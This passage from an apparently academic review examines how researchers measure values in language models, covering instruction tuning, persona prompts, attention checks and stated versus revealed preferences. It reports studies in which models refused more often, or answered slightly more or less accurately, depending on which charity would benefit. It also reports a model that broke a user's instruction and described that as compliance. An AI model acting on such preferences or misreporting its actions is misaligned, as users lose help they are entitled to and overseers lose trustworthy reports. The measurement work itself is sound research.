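Tuning raised $\eta^2$ in every pair on the original items, by .196 on average, but its average effect on the rewritten items was close to zero. This result also counts against the simpler explanation that tuning just makes a model's answers less noisy, because less noise should have raised $\eta^2$ on both sets.

The sample is only four pairs. To test whether tuning had a larger effect on the original items, Song and colleagues used a sign-flip test, which calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as strong if each pair were equally likely to go either way. Four pairs can go $2^4 = 16$ ways, and only one has all four in the predicted direction. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/16, or .0625. The study obtained this value, but no result from four pairs could have passed the usual 5% threshold.

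The size of the effect also varies by pair. The gain on the original items exceeded the gain on the rewritten ones by at least .24 in three pairs but by only .03 in the fourth, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The four models come from two families, so they aren't four independent tests of how developers tune models.

Most base models also scored well above .231 on both sets of items. Some of the structure in the answers therefore comes from the original training on text, before instruction tuning.

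### How well the rewriting worked

The comparison depends on whether the rewriting removed the cues and changed little else. In one check, a program that compares the meanings of texts matched 77.5% of the original items to the right value but only 42.5% of the rewritten ones, suggesting that many cues were removed. But when the eight language models judged the items themselves, their average F1 only fell from .70 to .63, so they could still recognise most of what they had recognised before.

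The rewritten items also describe specific habits, whereas the originals say that something is important to a person. For example, two universalism items now describe people who sort their recycling and people who are delighted by news of a ceasefire. Someone could easily do one without the other, so human answers to the rewritten items might also cluster less by value. Both checks relied on computer models, so they don't measure how much less.

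Across the eight tuned models in the main study, $\eta^2$ fell from .526 to .432 after rewriting. It fell in only five of the eight, and the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = .078). Rankings from the rewritten PVQ agreed somewhat better with the rankings from the replies (average $\rho$ = .42, up from .31). So more concrete items may be a better guide to how models respond to users, although the agreement is still far from strong.

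Song and colleagues didn't find the same effect of tuning on personality questionnaires. On the original 44-item inventory, $\eta^2$ averaged .379 for the four base models and .361 for the tuned ones. With tuning, it rose by .277 for Gemma3-27B and fell by .362 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Rewriting the items lowered it in all four base models, from an average of .379 to .192. If cues explain this drop, models can recognise a trait from its wording without instruction tuning.

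### Whether the changes reach the replies

After instruction tuning, the models' questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and the personality trait agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by .88 points on average. In their replies to users, the same scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, and the average change was zero. If tuning had given the models firmer values, we might expect their replies to change in the same direction as their questionnaire answers.

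Part of the rise in questionnaire scores may come from more decisive answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' probabilities can become nearly even when averaged over different orders of the options. On a scale from 1 to 6, an even spread has a mean of 3.5. Tuning could therefore raise a model's score well above the midpoint by making its probabilities less even, even if the base model already leaned slightly towards benevolence.

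Tuning did change the replies. To compare the changes across all ten values, Song and colleagues used the cosine, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\sum_v a_v b_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v a_v^2}\sqrt{\sum_v b_v^2}}$$

The changes in the replies were similar across pairs of models (average cosine .78), but within a pair they didn't match the changes on the PVQ (average cosine −.10). Tuning seems to have shifted the replies of different models in a common direction that didn't show up in their PVQ answers.

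The importance of this mismatch depends on the replies. The Value Portrait collection contains 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, advice forums and advice columns, each with five ready-made replies. In an earlier study, 681 people filled in the 21-item PVQ and a short personality test, and rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts towards a value if its ratings correlated at .30 or more with people's scores on that value.

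To score a value, Song and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the relevant replies:

$$S_v = \frac{1}{|Q_v|}\sum_{q\in Q_v}\frac{1}{|R_{v,q}|}\sum_{r\in R_{v,q}}\ln P(r\mid q)$$

Here $Q_v$ is the set of queries with at least one reply linked to value $v$, and $R_{v,q}$ is the set of those replies to query $q$. A reply's probability falls sharply with its length. If each token has a probability of .5, a reply of 20 tokens has a log-probability of about −14 and one of 40 tokens about −28. A value could therefore look unimportant just because its replies are long. The gap between the questionnaires and the replies remained significant when the researchers averaged over tokens instead, so length alone doesn't explain it.

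In the eight tuned models, the replies did not cluster by value. Their average $\eta^2$ was .038, compared with .040 for random labels. But the signal is weak even in people. With human ratings of the same replies, $\eta^2$ was .084, compared with a baseline of .023. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they would identify with, but the partial correlation for single ratings was only .06. Some of the mismatch in models may therefore come from a noisy set of replies.

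Fixed replies also can't show what a model would write on its own. Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies to every query, then ranked these and the five fixed replies by probability. The highest-ranked fixed reply typically came fourth out of 15, so at least one of the five was usually plausible. But the method also counts replies that the model might almost never produce.

### Tuned models as stand-ins for people

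Song and colleagues also tested whether tuned models change their values when told to answer as a particular kind of person. They gave seven models eight persona prompts and used cosine similarity to compare the resulting changes in value profiles with differences among 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey. A cosine of 1 means that the prompt changed the model's profile in the direction expected from the human data.

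| Persona | 40-item PVQ | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 to 39 | .95 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or older | .89 | .05 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .65 |
| Right-wing | .70 | −.69 |
| Male | .68 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .62 |
| Education below university | .53 | −.40 |
| University education | .10 | .35 |
| Average | .60 | −.03 |

On the questionnaire, most personas changed the profile in roughly the right direction, but the average change, relative to the spread of scores in the original profile, was more than three times as large as the difference among people. In the replies, the direction of change was no better than chance overall. The prompts to answer as a man and as a woman both lowered achievement and raised benevolence in the replies, which suggests that adding any persona may have had an effect of its own.

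These results fit the idea that tuned models recognise what PVQ items measure. If a model recognises that an item is about tradition and has learned to link older age with valuing tradition, it can produce the expected answer. Applying that link is much harder when a reply's connection to tradition is barely visible. But this experiment had no base models, so it doesn't show that tuning is responsible.

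Grief-Albert and colleagues did include base models. They compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. In one task, each model answered in its own words as a survey participant, and another language model assigned these answers to the survey's options. In the other task, the model directly predicted what share of people would choose each option. These are the average Wasserstein distances from the real answers, so lower numbers are better:

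| Model | Answering as people, base | Answering as people, tuned | Predicting shares, base | Predicting shares, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | .457 | .703 | .492 | .422 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | .415 | .573 | .605 | .603 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | .443 | .643 | .460 | .347 |

The tuned models could describe how opinions are distributed in a population fairly well, and mostly better than the base models, but they were worse at reproducing that distribution in their own answers. The base models shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human answers, similarly found that instruction-tuned models were less accurate on questions where people disagreed, while base models were more accurate on them.

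Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide much more evidence in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, though they studied behavioural experiments, not values. Their dataset contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the response a person actually gave. Base models assigned more than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average effect of instruction tuning was small, at .11 standard deviations, but in Alibaba's Qwen family it grew from .02 for Qwen2 to .16 for Qwen3.5.

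More confident answers don't fully explain this result either, because Binz and colleagues found that tuning changed how often the models' top choice matched people's responses. If tuning had only made the models more confident in the same answers, that rate would have stayed the same. They also found that adding facts about a participant, such as age, nationality and education, barely helped a model predict that person's responses.

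Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people better than its base model even on new tasks, by .28 standard deviations. Assistants therefore seem to become less human-like because of what developers train them to do, rather than because of fine-tuning itself. Tuned models could still have stable values, since an assistant with firm values of its own might imitate a divided population poorly.

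### Firmer values or better recognition

The evidence so far favours better recognition as the explanation for how tuning changes PVQ answers. Tuning made answers cluster more by value only on the original items, and the changes on the questionnaire didn't appear in the replies. This evidence is modest because it comes from four pairs of models, imperfectly rewritten items and a weak set of replies.

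Some evidence points towards firmer tendencies. Replies changed in similar ways across the four pairs, which suggests that developers are training different models in a common direction. Some people would reasonably call the result a set of values, but if it is one, the PVQ measures it badly. Santurkar and colleagues' data offer less support, because tuning didn't clearly make the models' opinions more consistent across topics. They calculated the share of topics on which the demographic group closest to a model was also the group closest to it overall. This share was .562 for davinci and .575 for the tuned text-davinci-003, but it fell from .622 for the small base model ada to .388 for its tuned counterpart.

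The two explanations can both be true. A model has to recognise that a question about a sick parent involves benevolence before any priority it gives to benevolence can affect its reply. Better recognition could therefore make the model's real priorities easier to see, and also make it easier for the model to give the expected answer.

A better test would be to train copies of one base model towards different values without using a questionnaire, then check whether their questionnaire scores and replies both follow the training. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for personality. They fine-tuned models on about 2,100 essays by people with known personality profiles, and asked the models to answer a questionnaire for each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low scores on five traits. Some of the models were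 already chat models, so the study didn't compare base and instruction-tuned versions.

Fine-tuning reduced the variance of the answers by about 15% to 33%. But in the main results, no fine-tuned model matched more than two of the 32 target profiles, while guessing would match one on average and Gemma 7B matched three before fine-tuning. The lower variance may not be an improvement, because Rajput and colleagues calculated it across all 32 targets. It could mean that the models distinguished less between the personalities they were supposed to show. They blame the training essays, which weren't written to reveal these traits. Training on replies that consistently favour one value over another would be a fairer test of fine-tuning.

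## Telling a value from an instruction being followed

A model may seem to have weak or unstable values because it follows instructions badly. If it follows them well, it may seem to hold values that came from the prompt.

### Unreadable answers and weak values

Suppose a model would rate a benevolence item 5 on a 6-point scale, but 30% of its replies are unreadable and the researcher scores them as 3.5, the midpoint. The mean becomes

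$$.70 \times 5 + .30 \times 3.5 = 4.55$$

Other scores also move towards the midpoint. If the model would rate power items 2, its mean for power rises to 2.45, and the gap between benevolence and power shrinks from 3 to 2.1. The model also looks unstable, because its recorded answers to the benevolence item have a standard deviation of about .69 even though every readable answer is a 5.

Leaving out the unreadable replies solves this only if the chance of getting one doesn't depend on the answer the model would have given. Suppose a model would rate one power item 1 and another 3, but always declines to answer the first. Its average power score is then 3 instead of 2.

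### Values supplied by the prompt

A prompt can supply a priority, a role or a reason to be consistent. The clearest example of a supplied priority is value-prompting, in which researchers tell a model which value it holds. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera did this with seven open models in *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), using one prompt for each of Schwartz's ten values and running each question 100 times per prompt. The prompt for power begins, "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power."

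The researchers then combined the runs into simulated populations, calculated how the values correlated with one another on the 40-item PVQ, and compared the resulting map of values with the human one. On a scale where 1 means identical maps, the models scored between .71 and .88. The models also filled in five other questionnaires, on charity, helping, everyday habits and personality. The table of correlations between values and these answers resembled the human table, and the two tables correlated at .46 to .68 on average, depending on the model. This measure depends on whether the same correlations are relatively high or low in both tables, so a model could do well even if its correlations were all much stronger than people's.

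The results show that models have learned a lot about which values and attitudes go together. Each prompt names a single value, and the model has to infer what someone who prizes power would think of tradition or of giving to charity. But the same description preceded every questionnaire, as with the short biographies in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, so the description could have produced the links between the questionnaires. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' inner states.

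They also replaced the description with a PVQ that a value-prompted model had already filled in. This lowered the average correlation with the human table from .59 to .42, but the effect varied a lot between models. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well with the completed questionnaire (.68) as with the description (.66), while the correlation for Qwen3-235B fell from .56 to .17. Some models can therefore treat earlier answers as an instruction, which is a risk whenever researchers ask about values and behaviour in the same conversation.

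Giving a model a role can have a similar effect. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), Andersen and Dichas gave six small open models a questionnaire about moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) rather than Schwartz's values. A persona prompt described an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent with a moderate moral outlook, without mentioning any scores. In the three models that could handle the questionnaire, this prompt reduced the distance from the average Norwegian profile by 44% to 77%. If the researchers had tested the models only with this persona, they might have concluded that the models share Norwegian morals.

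Some studies count it as evidence of validity when a biased prompt moves a scale in the expected direction. *MindShift* (2025) does this with a clinical personality test. Such movement shows that the items respond to what the prompt describes, but a model with no tendencies of its own would pass this validity check perfectly if it followed every instruction.

### Four controls

Each of the following controls rules out a different explanation for a score, so a study ideally needs all four.

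| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A task in the same format with a known answer | The model can't read the items or use the scale | Where a consistent answer comes from |
| A behavioural test with no instruction to act on preferences | The behaviour appears because the prompt asked for it | Whether the test repeats the preference question in other words |
| Persona prompts that pull in opposite directions | The score is whatever the prompt asks for | Whether a score that hardly moves is firm or the model ignored the prompt |
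| Separate figures for invalid answers and instruction following | Unusable replies produced the score | Whether the usable replies reflect a value |

### Questions with a known answer

Survey researchers use attention checks to find people who answer without reading. Some checks repeat an earlier item, and others make a claim so unlikely that everyone should disagree. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) gives the example "I can speak every language in the world fluently." This would be a poor check for a language model, which might have fairly good reasons to agree.

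The questionnaire that Andersen and Dichas used has two such items, one that people should rate low and one that they should rate high. To pass, a model had to rate the first in the bottom half of the 6-point scale and the second in the top half. The researchers calculated the chance of this from the model's probabilities for the six digits, and required at least 92.2%, the pass rate among 1,282 Norwegians.

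Three of the six models failed the check. Qwen2.5-1.5B printed 5 for most items, and the two NorMistral models tended to write short Norwegian prose instead of a number. All three still had average scores close to the human averages on every foundation, so a study without the check might have called them the most human-like of the six.

Qwen3-8B passed 99% of the time with the usual scale but only about 30% of the time with the scale reversed. Adding the Norwegian persona raised the pass rate on the reversed scale to about 98%. Because the persona changed how well the model used the scale, Andersen and Dichas couldn't attribute the change in the model's moral profile to the persona's morals alone.

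Two items are too few for a strict check. A respondent who picks ratings at random would pass both items 25% of the time, but would pass all six items of a longer check only 1.6% of the time. More items would also make the check less dependent on any one awkward question. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) notes that attentive people sometimes fail because they misread the instructions, and that this can bias results in either direction.

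### How far opposed prompts move a score

To find out how much of a score comes from the prompt, researchers can assign the model two opposite personas. Let $v$ be the score the model would give without a persona, and let $T_+$ and $T_-$ be the scores that would fit the two personas perfectly. If $\lambda$ is how far the model follows the prompt, from 0 to 1, a simple formula for its two scores is

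$$S_{\pm} = (1-\lambda)v + \lambda T_{\pm}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{S_+-S_-}{T_+-T_-}$$

If one persona should score 6 for benevolence and the other 1, and the model scores 5.5 and 2.5 under them, then $\lambda$ is .6 and either equation gives a $v$ of 4.75. If the model also scores about 4.75 without a persona, the formula describes it reasonably well. A $\lambda$ near 1 means that a score measured under a persona mostly describes the persona, not that the model has no values of its own.

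A $\lambda$ near 0 is harder to interpret. Andersen and Dichas gave models one persona that stressed care and fairness and another that stressed loyalty, authority and tradition. They then added up how far the scores moved in the expected directions, out of a possible 60 points. The three models that passed the attention check moved by 20.0 to 32.6 points, while the two that failed it, NorMistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, moved by only 1.8 and 0.4. Without the check, these small shifts might have been mistaken for firm moral values.

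A test needs to include opposite instructions, because a model may already prefer what one of them asks for. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) had twelve models choose over 15 rounds between taking an imaginary marshmallow and waiting. In one version, waiting gave the larger reward and the user told the model to take the marshmallow. In the other, taking it gave the larger reward and the user told the model to wait. Seven models mostly obeyed both instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited in every trial of both versions, so they would have looked completely defiant if tested only on the first and completely obedient if tested only on the second.

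Bühler and colleagues conclude that these two models accept being stopped but resist being exploited. A habit of waiting would produce the same results, and trials without an instruction would help to distinguish the two explanations. The study also shows that disobedience can result from a misunderstanding. When told to wait, Qwen3-30B-A3B took the marshmallow in the last round of 13 of 20 trials because it mistakenly treated the session as over, and it described this as following the instruction.

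### Stability under personas

The same problem affects studies that use personas to measure stability. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), an influential early example, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues gave the 40-item PVQ to 21 models, now long outdated. Each model first held a short conversation with a copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. In some runs the model had no persona, and in others it played one of 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or one of 50 real people.

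The study distinguishes two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is high if, for example, Gandalf scores above the same characters on benevolence whatever the conversation was about. Ipsative stability is high if a single respondent keeps its ten values in the same order.

Without a persona, the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an ipsative stability of .84. When it played the Tolkien characters, its rank-order stability was only .43. In a test of longer conversations, rank-order stability fell from .42 after three messages to .15 after 43, while ipsative stability stayed high. The characters drifted towards the same value profile. For comparison, the study cites rank-order stabilities of .57 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and .66 for adults from age 20 to 28.

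Weak role-playing could explain this pattern even if the model's own priorities never changed. Suppose a character's score is the model's default score, plus $\lambda$ times the difference between that character's proper score and the default, plus noise. Let $V_d$ be the variance of the defaults across values, $V_p$ the variance of the differences that define the characters, and $V_e$ the variance of the noise. If these are independent, the expected stabilities are

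$$r_{\text{rank-order}} = \frac{\lambda^2V_p}{\lambda^2V_p+V_e}, \qquad r_{\text{ipsative}} = \frac{V_d+\lambda^2V_p}{V_d+\lambda^2V_p+V_e}$$

With $V_d = V_p = 1$ and $V_e = .2$, a model that plays its characters fully ($\lambda = 1$) has a rank-order stability of .83 and an ipsative stability of .91. If $\lambda$ falls to .3, rank-order stability drops to .31 but ipsative stability is still .84. The low rank-order figures are therefore evidence that the model stopped playing its characters fully, which is a failure to follow instructions, rather than evidence that its own values were unstable.

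Kovač and colleagues also let the characters give a beggar up to ten coins. Characters with higher benevolence scores gave more, but the correlation was below .3 even for the best model. As with value-prompting, the same character description influenced both the questionnaire score and the number of coins given.

### Behaviour that the prompt doesn't ask for

A persona prompt often states the behaviour it is meant to produce. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) contrasts this with tasks in which a model has to infer that a trait, such as caution about risk, is relevant to a routine action. To test a model's own values, researchers have to leave both the behaviour and the trait out of the prompt.

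The fullest test of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five unnamed leading models' preferences among 72 potential donation recipients, rather than their abstract values.

The models went through all 2,556 pairs five times, choosing the entity with "the most positive impact on the world". The researchers converted the choices to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Every entity started at 1,500 and the ratings were updated only once, so an entity with $W$ wins in $n$ comparisons simply gets

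$$R = 1500 + 32\left(W-\frac{n}{2}\right)$$

The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, from best to worst for the world. The two orders correlated at .91 to .92 in all five models.

As a control, the models sorted the same entities alphabetically, again both in pairs and as a list. The orders from the two formats correlated at .999 or higher, so the models could handle both formats. The alphabetical order barely correlated with the preference order (.06 to .09), so the preferences didn't come from a habit of favouring names early in the alphabet.

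However, sorting names alphabetically only requires following an instruction, and the models did it even more consistently than they expressed preferences. The preference prompts also stated a criterion, impact on the world, and a model could be consistent by reporting common opinion, as with Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. The control therefore rules out confusion about the task but doesn't show whose preferences the models were reporting.

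Slama and colleagues then put the entities into requests from an imaginary user, in separate conversations, without telling the models to act on their preferences. These are the correlations with the preference order:

| Model | Choice of donation | Division of $100,000 | Refusing to advise | Reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .94 | .91 | .57 | .15 |
| B | .96 | .80 | .76 | .55 |
| C | .98 | .90 | .83 | .64 |
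| D | .98 | .90 | .66 | −.24 |
| E | .98 | .90 | .81 | −.10 |

A positive figure for refusals means that the model refused more often when the less preferred entities were involved.

The donation results are less impressive than they look because the donation question is very close to the preference question. The user has won $1,000 in a lottery and asks which of two entities to give it to. The natural answer is the one that does more good, which the model had already been asked to identify. The donation choices matched the pairwise preferences more closely than the direct ranking did, although the comparison isn't exact because the ranking covered only half of the entities. The prompt for the $100,000 included an instruction to give more money to "more useful" entities. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that calling the choice subjective may have given the models permission to use their own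 preferences.

The donation advice is therefore better seen as another measure of the same judgement than as independent behaviour. It still matters to users, who may not know that the model ranks charities so consistently. A test further removed from that judgement would use a task that doesn't require a choice, such as summarising each entity's record.

### Refusals and work for a cause

Refusals are better evidence of a model's values because the prompt doesn't ask for them. To measure refusals, Slama and colleagues stopped using the techniques that had suppressed them and repeated each donation question until the model named one of the two entities, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts for the entities they ranked lower.

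Training models to avoid controversy, rather than preference, could explain this. If the low-ranked entities are also the controversial ones, such training could both lower their rankings and increase refusals. Consistent with this, the need to stay neutral was the stated reason for 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least preferred quarter of entities in models C, D and E, but only 1% to 2% of those involving the most preferred quarter.

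The reading task is less like the preference question. The user needs the answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage, and promises to donate a $1,000 prize to a named entity if the model answers correctly. The prompt asks for the correct answer whatever the entity, so a model that let its preferences affect its answer would be going against the instruction.

Models B and C were more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit, and models A and E showed no clear relationship. Model D tended to be less accurate when a preferred entity would benefit. Its correlation of −.24 missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, but a second set of 3,270 questions gave a significant −.29. The positive effects were tiny. Model C's correlation of .64 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A rank correlation can still be high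 in such cases because it is based on the order of the values, not the size of the differences.

Results for refusals in the reading task were also mixed. Model C refused more often when a less preferred entity would benefit (.69), while model D refused more often when a more preferred one would (−.54).

Finally, the models worked with software tools on 53 general tasks and 16 hacking challenges, each on behalf of their five most preferred and five least preferred entities. Preference had no significant effect, but these tests would have missed an effect as small as the one in the reading task. If about half the attempts succeeded, only differences of at least roughly 4 percentage points on the general tasks and 7 on the hacking challenges would be significant.

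These results mean that a model's consistent ranking is weak evidence of how it will behave when it is doing something other than ranking. The stated preferences may still be real. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override them when a user needs a task done. A model could rank one charity far above another and still work equally hard for both, as many professionals would.

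### Counting invalid answers

The same study shows why researchers shouldn't treat invalid answers as random noise. In their first attempt, Slama and colleagues got so many refusals, apparently related to the models' preferences, that they couldn't interpret the accuracy data. They then started each reply with a statement of compliance, or told the model to begin with one, and repeated failed questions. With these changes, at least 93.3% of questions in every task produced a valid answer. If they had published only those answers, readers would not have known about the refusals.

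Larger models don't necessarily give fewer invalid answers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared people and models in survey experiments. Between 0.2% and 0.8% of people's answers were invalid. Base models had much higher rates than instruction-tuned ones, but the largest model, Llama 70B, had the most invalid answers in both its base and tuned versions. Since missing answers alone were often enough for Shao and colleagues to identify a model, it makes sense to publish the counts for each model and each value as well as an overall rate.

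### Measuring instruction following independently

A low rate of invalid answers shows that a model can produce the required format, but not that it follows instructions closely. To measure that, researchers can add a score from a separate test. A common choice is IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested how stable such scores are when the prompt changes slightly. For each of 541 IFEval prompts, they used a language model to write nine variants. Three rephrased the request, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three changed a detail such as the number of words. They counted how often each of 46 models met the original requirement, or its adjusted version, in the original prompt and all nine variants.

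GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% when it had to succeed on all ten wordings, a relative drop of 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B did worst, falling from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%. These drops exaggerate the effect of wording, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance on each prompt, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time.

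The change in rankings is more useful for questionnaire research. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th when all ten wordings counted. Testing a single wording can therefore give a misleading picture of which models follow instructions dependably. The resulting score also doesn't directly estimate how well a model will fill in a questionnaire, since printing one digit is much easier than writing a blog post of around 450 words.

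### The missing comparison across models

No published study seems to isolate how much a model's ability to follow instructions affects the reliability of its questionnaire answers. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of base and tuned models, and it is mixed. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found more stable personality profiles in tuned models, while the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites work by Moore and colleagues in which base models were more consistent on value-laden questions. Tuning changes much more than instruction following, so neither result shows the effect of instruction following alone.

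A simple correlation across models wouldn't settle it either, because newer and larger models tend to be better at many things at once. Suppose instruction following correlates with questionnaire reliability at .60, but general ability correlates with instruction following at .80 and with reliability at .70. The correlation that remains after holding general ability constant is

$$\frac{.60-(.80)(.70)}{\sqrt{(1-.80^2)(1-.70^2)}} \approx .09$$

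Even a study with all 46 of Dong and colleagues' models couldn't distinguish .09 from zero.

Testing the same model in two ways would avoid this problem. Researchers could give it a questionnaire several times with free-text replies and several times with software that permits only valid ratings. If the answers were much more reliable with the software, failures to follow the format would explain much of the instability in the free-text answers. Researchers would still have to count refusals in the free-text version.

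## Comparing stated values with choices in concrete situations

A model may rank privacy low when a researcher asks which values matter most, but protect it whenever a described situation puts it at risk. To find such differences, researchers compare two rankings of the same values, one based on stated preferences and one on revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a model says it values or would choose when asked in the abstract. A revealed preference is a priority that researchers infer from choices in concrete situations. Economists usually use "revealed preference" for choices that people carry out, such as purchases, but in most studies of language models the choice is hypothetical. The model only reads about a situation and answers with a letter.

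### From two sets of answers to one correlation

To get the stated ranking, researchers ask the model which of two values is more important, for every pair of values, in both orders and usually in several wordings. A value's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Researchers then take dilemmas with two possible actions, label which values support each action, and ask the model to choose. The values supporting the chosen action count as winning against those supporting the other. The researchers rank the values by win rate in each set of results and compute Spearman's $\rho$ between the two rankings. Each question needs its own conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

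In an invented example with five values, a model answers 20 abstract questions and 100 dilemmas. Each value appears in 8 of the questions and 40 of the dilemmas.

| Value | Stated wins (of 8) | Stated rank | Wins in dilemmas (of 40) | Win rate in dilemmas | Revealed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 8 | 1 | 26 | .65 | 2 |
| Care | 6 | 2 | 14 | .35 | 4 |
| Freedom | 4 | 3 | 20 | .50 | 3 |
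| Privacy | 2 | 4 | 32 | .80 | 1 |
| Creativity | 0 | 5 | 8 | .20 | 5 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{5(5^2-1)} = .30$$

Most of the disagreement comes from privacy. For the other four values, $\rho$ is .80. With only five values, one unusual value can determine the result.

Win rates are a fair summary only if all values face the same opponents. In real dilemmas, care might mostly compete with truthfulness while freedom mostly competes with creativity. Elo scores allow for this by making a win over a strong opponent worth more. If values $i$ and $j$ have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected result for $i$ and its new score are

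$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i' = R_i + K(S_i-E_i)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ controls how far one result moves the score. With $K = 32$, a value at 1,600 that meets one at 1,400 has an expected result of .76. It gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

### Sixteen values in dilemmas about AI

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, 2025) applied this procedure to 16 values, including truthfulness, care and privacy. They derived the list from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,000 dilemmas that an advanced AI system might face and labelled the values behind each action. In one dilemma, an AI learns that another AI has been faking its medical research results, but exposing the fraud would stop trials that are helping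 terminally ill patients.

The stated rankings came from 1,200 questions covering every pair of values in both orders and five wordings. The correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −.115 for GPT-4o and −.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. Adding definitions of the values to the stated questions hardly changed the rankings ($\rho$ of .976 and .991 with the originals), so the mismatch probably doesn't come from vague value names.

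With 16 values, a correlation has to reach about .50 in either direction to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, so the negative correlations here aren't evidence that the models do the opposite of what they say. The stated rankings seem to have been a poor guide to the dilemma choices, but with so few values, the results are also compatible with a moderate positive relation.

Chiu and colleagues also report that revealed preferences were more consistent than stated ones. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alpha was .762 across five kinds of dilemma and .550 across the five wordings of the stated questions. For GPT-4o, the figures were .692 and .629. The difference may be partly due to the larger amount of data on revealed preferences. Each value had only 30 comparisons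 per wording, while the five most common kinds of dilemma must average at least 333 dilemmas each, and an action often had several values behind it.

A bigger problem is that a revealed ranking depends on which values the dilemmas group together. These dilemmas were developed from questions about risky behaviour such as deception and power-seeking. A model could always choose the more cautious action, regardless of the individual values involved. If privacy supported that action in 80% of the dilemmas where it appears, and creativity did so in 20%, their win rates would be .80 and .20.

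Chiu and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible. The models' chosen actions were 2.89 times as likely to involve power-seeking when creativity supported them, but 0.21 times as likely when respect did. All the leading models ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. General caution is worth measuring, but a measure of it doesn't show how a model ranks 16 values.

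The revealed scores did predict performance on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests. Across 28 models, HarmBench performance correlated at .51 with the Elo score for privacy, .43 with truthfulness and −.48 with care. Six of the 16 values had significant correlations, when chance alone would produce about one. Caution could also explain this, since a cautious model would probably both favour privacy in the dilemmas and refuse more harmful requests.

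A regression could help to separate caution from specific values. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used one to study how models choose between drugs, policies and software tools, so they didn't measure values. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. They modelled the probability $p$ of choosing option A as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

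where $d_f$ is how much better A is than B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight the model appears to give that attribute. For value dilemmas, a researcher could include a term for each value and another for whether the action is risky. The weight on privacy would then show whether it matters beyond the model's general caution.

Freedman and Toni also asked the models which attribute had mattered most. The models named the attribute with the most influence in the fitted formula only 61% of the time. The formula predicted about 80% of new choices, so some mismatches must be due to its errors. Even so, a model's explanation of a single choice can be unreliable.

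### How large the gap is

The size of the gap between stated values and choices depends a lot on how researchers measure it. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested 56 values from Schwartz's theory in 132 contexts, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. For each value and context, a model rated its agreement with the value and, separately, chose between an action that expressed the value and one that opposed it. Each answer was an average over eight versions of the prompt. On health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power but chose the action that expressed it.

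The researchers reduced both answers to agree or disagree and calculated an F1 score. Of the seven models, GPT-4o-mini scored highest (.564) and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest (.179). GPT-4o-mini scored .67 in the American contexts and .47 in the Philippine ones.

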